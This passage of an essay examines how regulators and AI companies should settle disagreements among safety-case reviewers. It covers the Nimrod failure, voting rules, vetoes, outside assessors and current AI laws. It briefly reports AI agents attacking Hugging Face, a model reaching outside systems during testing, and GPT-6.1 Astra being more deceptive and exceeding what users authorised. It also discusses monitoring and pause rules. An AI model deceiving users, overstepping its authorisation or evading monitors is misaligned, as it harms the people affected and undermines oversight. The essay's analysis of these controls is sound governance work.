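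None of these arrangements requires every competent reviewer to agree. The Ministry of Defence doesn't require it either: the duty holder reads the report and then decides whether to use the system.

### How did the Nimrod safety case fail?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped and reached an exposed part of a very hot pipe. The aircraft's recent safety case covered that part of the plane but badly underestimated the risk of fire there.

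Three organisations had accepted the case. BAE Systems, which wrote most of it, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. It did not make this clear when it presented the results. The ministry's project team accepted the work without checking it properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the case although its staff had not read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork.

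An official who counted signatures would have found unanimous support, but there had been only one real assessment, and it was poor. QinetiQ was a separate company with a formal duty to challenge the case, yet it could not have given a good account of what it had checked, so formal independence wasn't enough either. A decision-maker should therefore ask what each reviewer checked before asking what they concluded.

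### Does writing a safety case invite bias?

In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification and regulation, Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT, argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Safety engineers analysing hazards traditionally assume instead that a system can fail, and look for ways it could. She also objected that an argument written late in a project can't improve the design much. Her examples included the Nimrod.

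Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from wanting approval, which a company following detailed rules also wants. That is true, but such a company doesn't have to spend months composing reasons to believe in its own product. A more practical reply is to have somebody else look for faults. The author may be biased as long as a competent reviewer has the time, the access and the duty to do this, though the reviewer in the Nimrod case had the duty and did not do the work.

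In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues proposed that a decision-maker should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous, alongside the safety case. A risk case is similar to the counter-case in Assurance 2.0. The International AI Safety Report has since cited the proposal, but Feakins and colleagues criticize it, pointing out that Clymer and colleagues describe it only briefly, that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected the method.

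The history seems less damaging than they suggest. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger instead of reassurance, but the same company would still have written the document. Clymer and colleagues want a second document that argues against the first. A ministry can reasonably reject a replacement for the safety case without showing that reading both sides is a bad idea.

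The proposal has other problems. The developer knows far more about its model than an outside critic, so a risk case may be weak simply because its author had poor access. Someone also has to pay for the risk case, and a critic paid by the developer has a reason to be gentle. Finally, a decision-maker who finds both the safety case and the risk case persuasive still needs a way to choose between them.

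### What do frontier AI cases leave out?

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. They argue that if none of the methods carry over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

Work on safety cases for AI has mostly left out the rest of the system's life before and after deployment. Clymer and colleagues wrote about decisions to deploy a model for a limited period, and later work has mostly done the same. In other industries, a safety case runs from design to retirement. An AI safety case that did so would record decisions such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data, and what the developer expected each decision to achieve.

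Another is a consistent list of hazards. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, but Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. In established practice, engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of what could go wrong, which they can link to the actions people must take in response.

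They also want a named "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or do more to reduce it. Their example is a model that has learned about biological weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove all of that material, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer then trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. But training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. Someone has to accept that new risk explicitly, and the safety case should record who did.

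Finally, Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into parts, such as a separate case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also read Hilton and colleagues as suggesting that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models, and they disagree. They think a well-run company matters even more when a model is powerful and nobody fully understands it.

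Most of this is good advice, and having a risk owner is directly relevant to disputes between reviewers, because they then know whom they are trying to convince. The advice about design is harder to follow. An aircraft engineer can explain why a design decision prevents a failure, whereas an AI developer often knows only that a training method seemed to help in tests. A complete record of such decisions would show that the developer had been careful, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The paper's safety argument is an illustration covering two hazards, and no developer has used it to make a decision.

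The paper also criticises Clymer and colleagues for wanting to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, yet it calls for industry standards itself. Carmakers have a standard for deriving safety requirements, and offshore operators have regulations that require a safety case, while AI developers have little of either. The criticism and the call for standards are compatible if the standards cover how to assess a hazard and leave the argument to the developer.

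### How many reviewers should have to say yes?

A panel that makes the decision itself needs a rule for combining its reviewers' verdicts. Suppose five reviewers judge each system independently, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether the system is safe or unsafe. If all five have to approve, the panel approves an unsafe system only when all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But it also rejects a safe system whenever at least one reviewer is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

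If three votes are enough, the panel goes wrong only when at least three reviewers do:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 systems are unsafe. Compared with a majority rule, unanimity would stop slightly less than one extra unsafe system and hold back about 361 extra safe ones. Unanimity is therefore worth using only if releasing an unsafe system is more than about 420 times as bad as holding back a safe one. For the more powerful version of Heron, Novak put the loss from an attack at 1,000 times the benefit of release and Bell put it at 10,000 times. If an unsafe version were certain to lead to an attack, both would want unanimity.

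All of this assumes that the reviewers make separate mistakes. Suppose instead that something occasionally misleads all five at once, such as a faulty test whose results they all rely on, while each reviewer's overall error rate stays at 10 percent:

| Cases where all five err together | Unanimity passes an unsafe system | Unanimity rejects a safe system | Majority errs either way |
|---|---|---|---|
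| None | 0.001% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 39% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 28% | 5.1% |

If reviewers share an error in 1 percent of cases, a unanimity rule lets through about 1,000 times as many unsafe systems as it would if they shared none. If they share an error in 5 percent of cases, unanimity stops hardly any more unsafe systems than a majority rule does, but still rejects more than five times as many safe ones. The loss from an unsafe release would then have to be nearly 1,600 times the benefit of a safe one to justify unanimity, so Novak would switch to a majority rule and Bell would not.

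A sixth reviewer who reads the same test results would do little to fix this. The panel would gain more by giving different evidence to one of its five reviewers, or by paying someone to check the test.

Developers can also resubmit a rejected system to a new panel. If ten panels each decide by majority and make independent errors, an unsafe system has about an 8 percent chance of passing at least once, even though any one panel would almost certainly reject it. A new panel should therefore start with the previous panel's objections and ask what has changed.

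### What can a panel do besides vote?

A vote gives a mild doubt the same weight as a fatal objection and leaves out the reasons for both. A decision-maker has at least four other tools and can combine them.

One approach is to set a burden of proof, which decides the outcome when nobody can show who is right. OpenAI adopted a strict version for its training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing possible misbehaviour. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to work out whether it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Nobody has to prove that the model did anything wrong,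 so an unresolved disagreement stops the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company's own staff decide whether an alert is false, so the rule still depends on their judgment.

A veto makes sense when only one person is qualified to make an objection. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about an earlier version of OpenAI's safety policy, suggests that four groups should all have to approve a risky deployment. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it, and their managers, who were under political pressure, went ahead.

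Requiring a company to give its head of safety a veto may also lead it to appoint somebody agreeable. That person might never see a reason to block a release, in which case a sharp critic who could only advise might be more useful. Vetoes are therefore safer if somebody other than the person running the project chooses who holds them.

Recording dissent, as Beatty and Moore recommend, is the least burdensome option. It matters most when the record goes to someone who can act on it, as British nuclear operators' reports of rejected advice do. If the record stays in the developer's files, it will mainly help investigators after an accident.

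A limited release reduces the possible harm when reviewers disagree about whether a system is safe. If Novak and Bell disagree about how customers will misuse Heron, releasing it to 50 customers for three months would give them evidence while limiting the harm. But this works only if the danger grows with the number of users. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented that, so for models like these the decision has to come before training or testing continues.

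### Who decides inside the companies?

The company that builds a frontier model usually also decides whether to accept its risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing risk reports, but Anthropic's leaders still decide what to do if an outside reviewer criticises one.

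On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubts that the cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

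The proposal is unusually specific about who decides. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior people would review each safety case, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

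If three such executives each independently missed an unsafe run 10 percent of the time, all three would miss it once in 1,000 times. But they would read the same document, work for the same company and know what a delay would cost, so the true rate is probably much higher. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi likes the vetoes but would extend them to the board and technical staff, so that they don't all sit at one level of management. The post also lists "dissents (pre-mortems)" among the guidelines. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why, which gives doubters a respectable reason to speak.

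In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described this as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. Cancelling the release seems to have served both safety and commercial interest, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, says in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that the company moves from one launch to the next without enough care. He calls for layers of redundancy and slow planning.

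OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see all of them.

### How much can outside assessors see?

In September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the work, the four organisations may get unfinished models, source code, training data and meetings with researchers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

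Apollo's six-person team has four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These would make sensible premises for a safety case, because if an outsider rejects one, it will be clear what is in dispute.

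Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better in one respect than METR's were with Anthropic. As thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

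Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who disagrees with the official safety case would probably hesitate to make contact. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

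None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Assessors can tell the public that a safety case is weak, which puts some pressure on the company, but their reports may come out after the company has made its decision.

### What do the laws add?

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that can overrule a developer. Its Code of Practice requires developers to send the written justification to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can evaluate a model itself, demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses.

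California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. The state can fine a company that breaks its published commitments, but it has no power to approve or reject a safety case. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

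OpenAI supports both laws and Illinois's SB 315. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) encourages other states to converge on the same safeguards. It also backs two California bills that had passed the legislature by September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. These bills would partly address the QinetiQ problem, since an assessor that could lose its registration has more reason to read the reports.

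In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord goes further than California on outside review but is legally weaker, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported that month. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its agreements with the four assessors.

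| | Written justification | Outside review | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, in risk reports | In some cases | The company |
| OpenAI's September proposal | Yes, before training continues | Separate agreements with four assessors | Senior executives, each with a veto |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, sent to the AI Office | Usually | The Commission, but only after release |
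| California and New York | Published framework and risk summaries | Disclosure only | The company |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Yes, by auditors | The company |

The American government has also tried refusing models without publishing the standard they had to meet. In June 2026, a former White House staff member argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a system of compulsory approval. By his account, the administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies, although nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to show to get permission. (The article carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views.) If he is right, developers could not make a safety case, which needs a stated claim that somebody will accept if the evidence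 is good enough.

Judges may decide some of these disputes. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until it has safeguards approved by a third party, though some commentators doubt that the request would survive a free speech challenge. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, ITPro reports. A court can force a company to stop, but it usually hears about a system only after something has gone wrong, and a judge is no better able than any other non-specialist to choose between Novak and Bell.

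Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI hopes that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Shared definitions could narrow some disputes between reviewers, such as how many clean trials are enough. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't intend these standards as a system of licensing or compulsory review before release. National governments would decide whether to write them into law.

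Under OpenAI's latest proposal, a developer whose model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) says the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold, even before assessing its safeguards.
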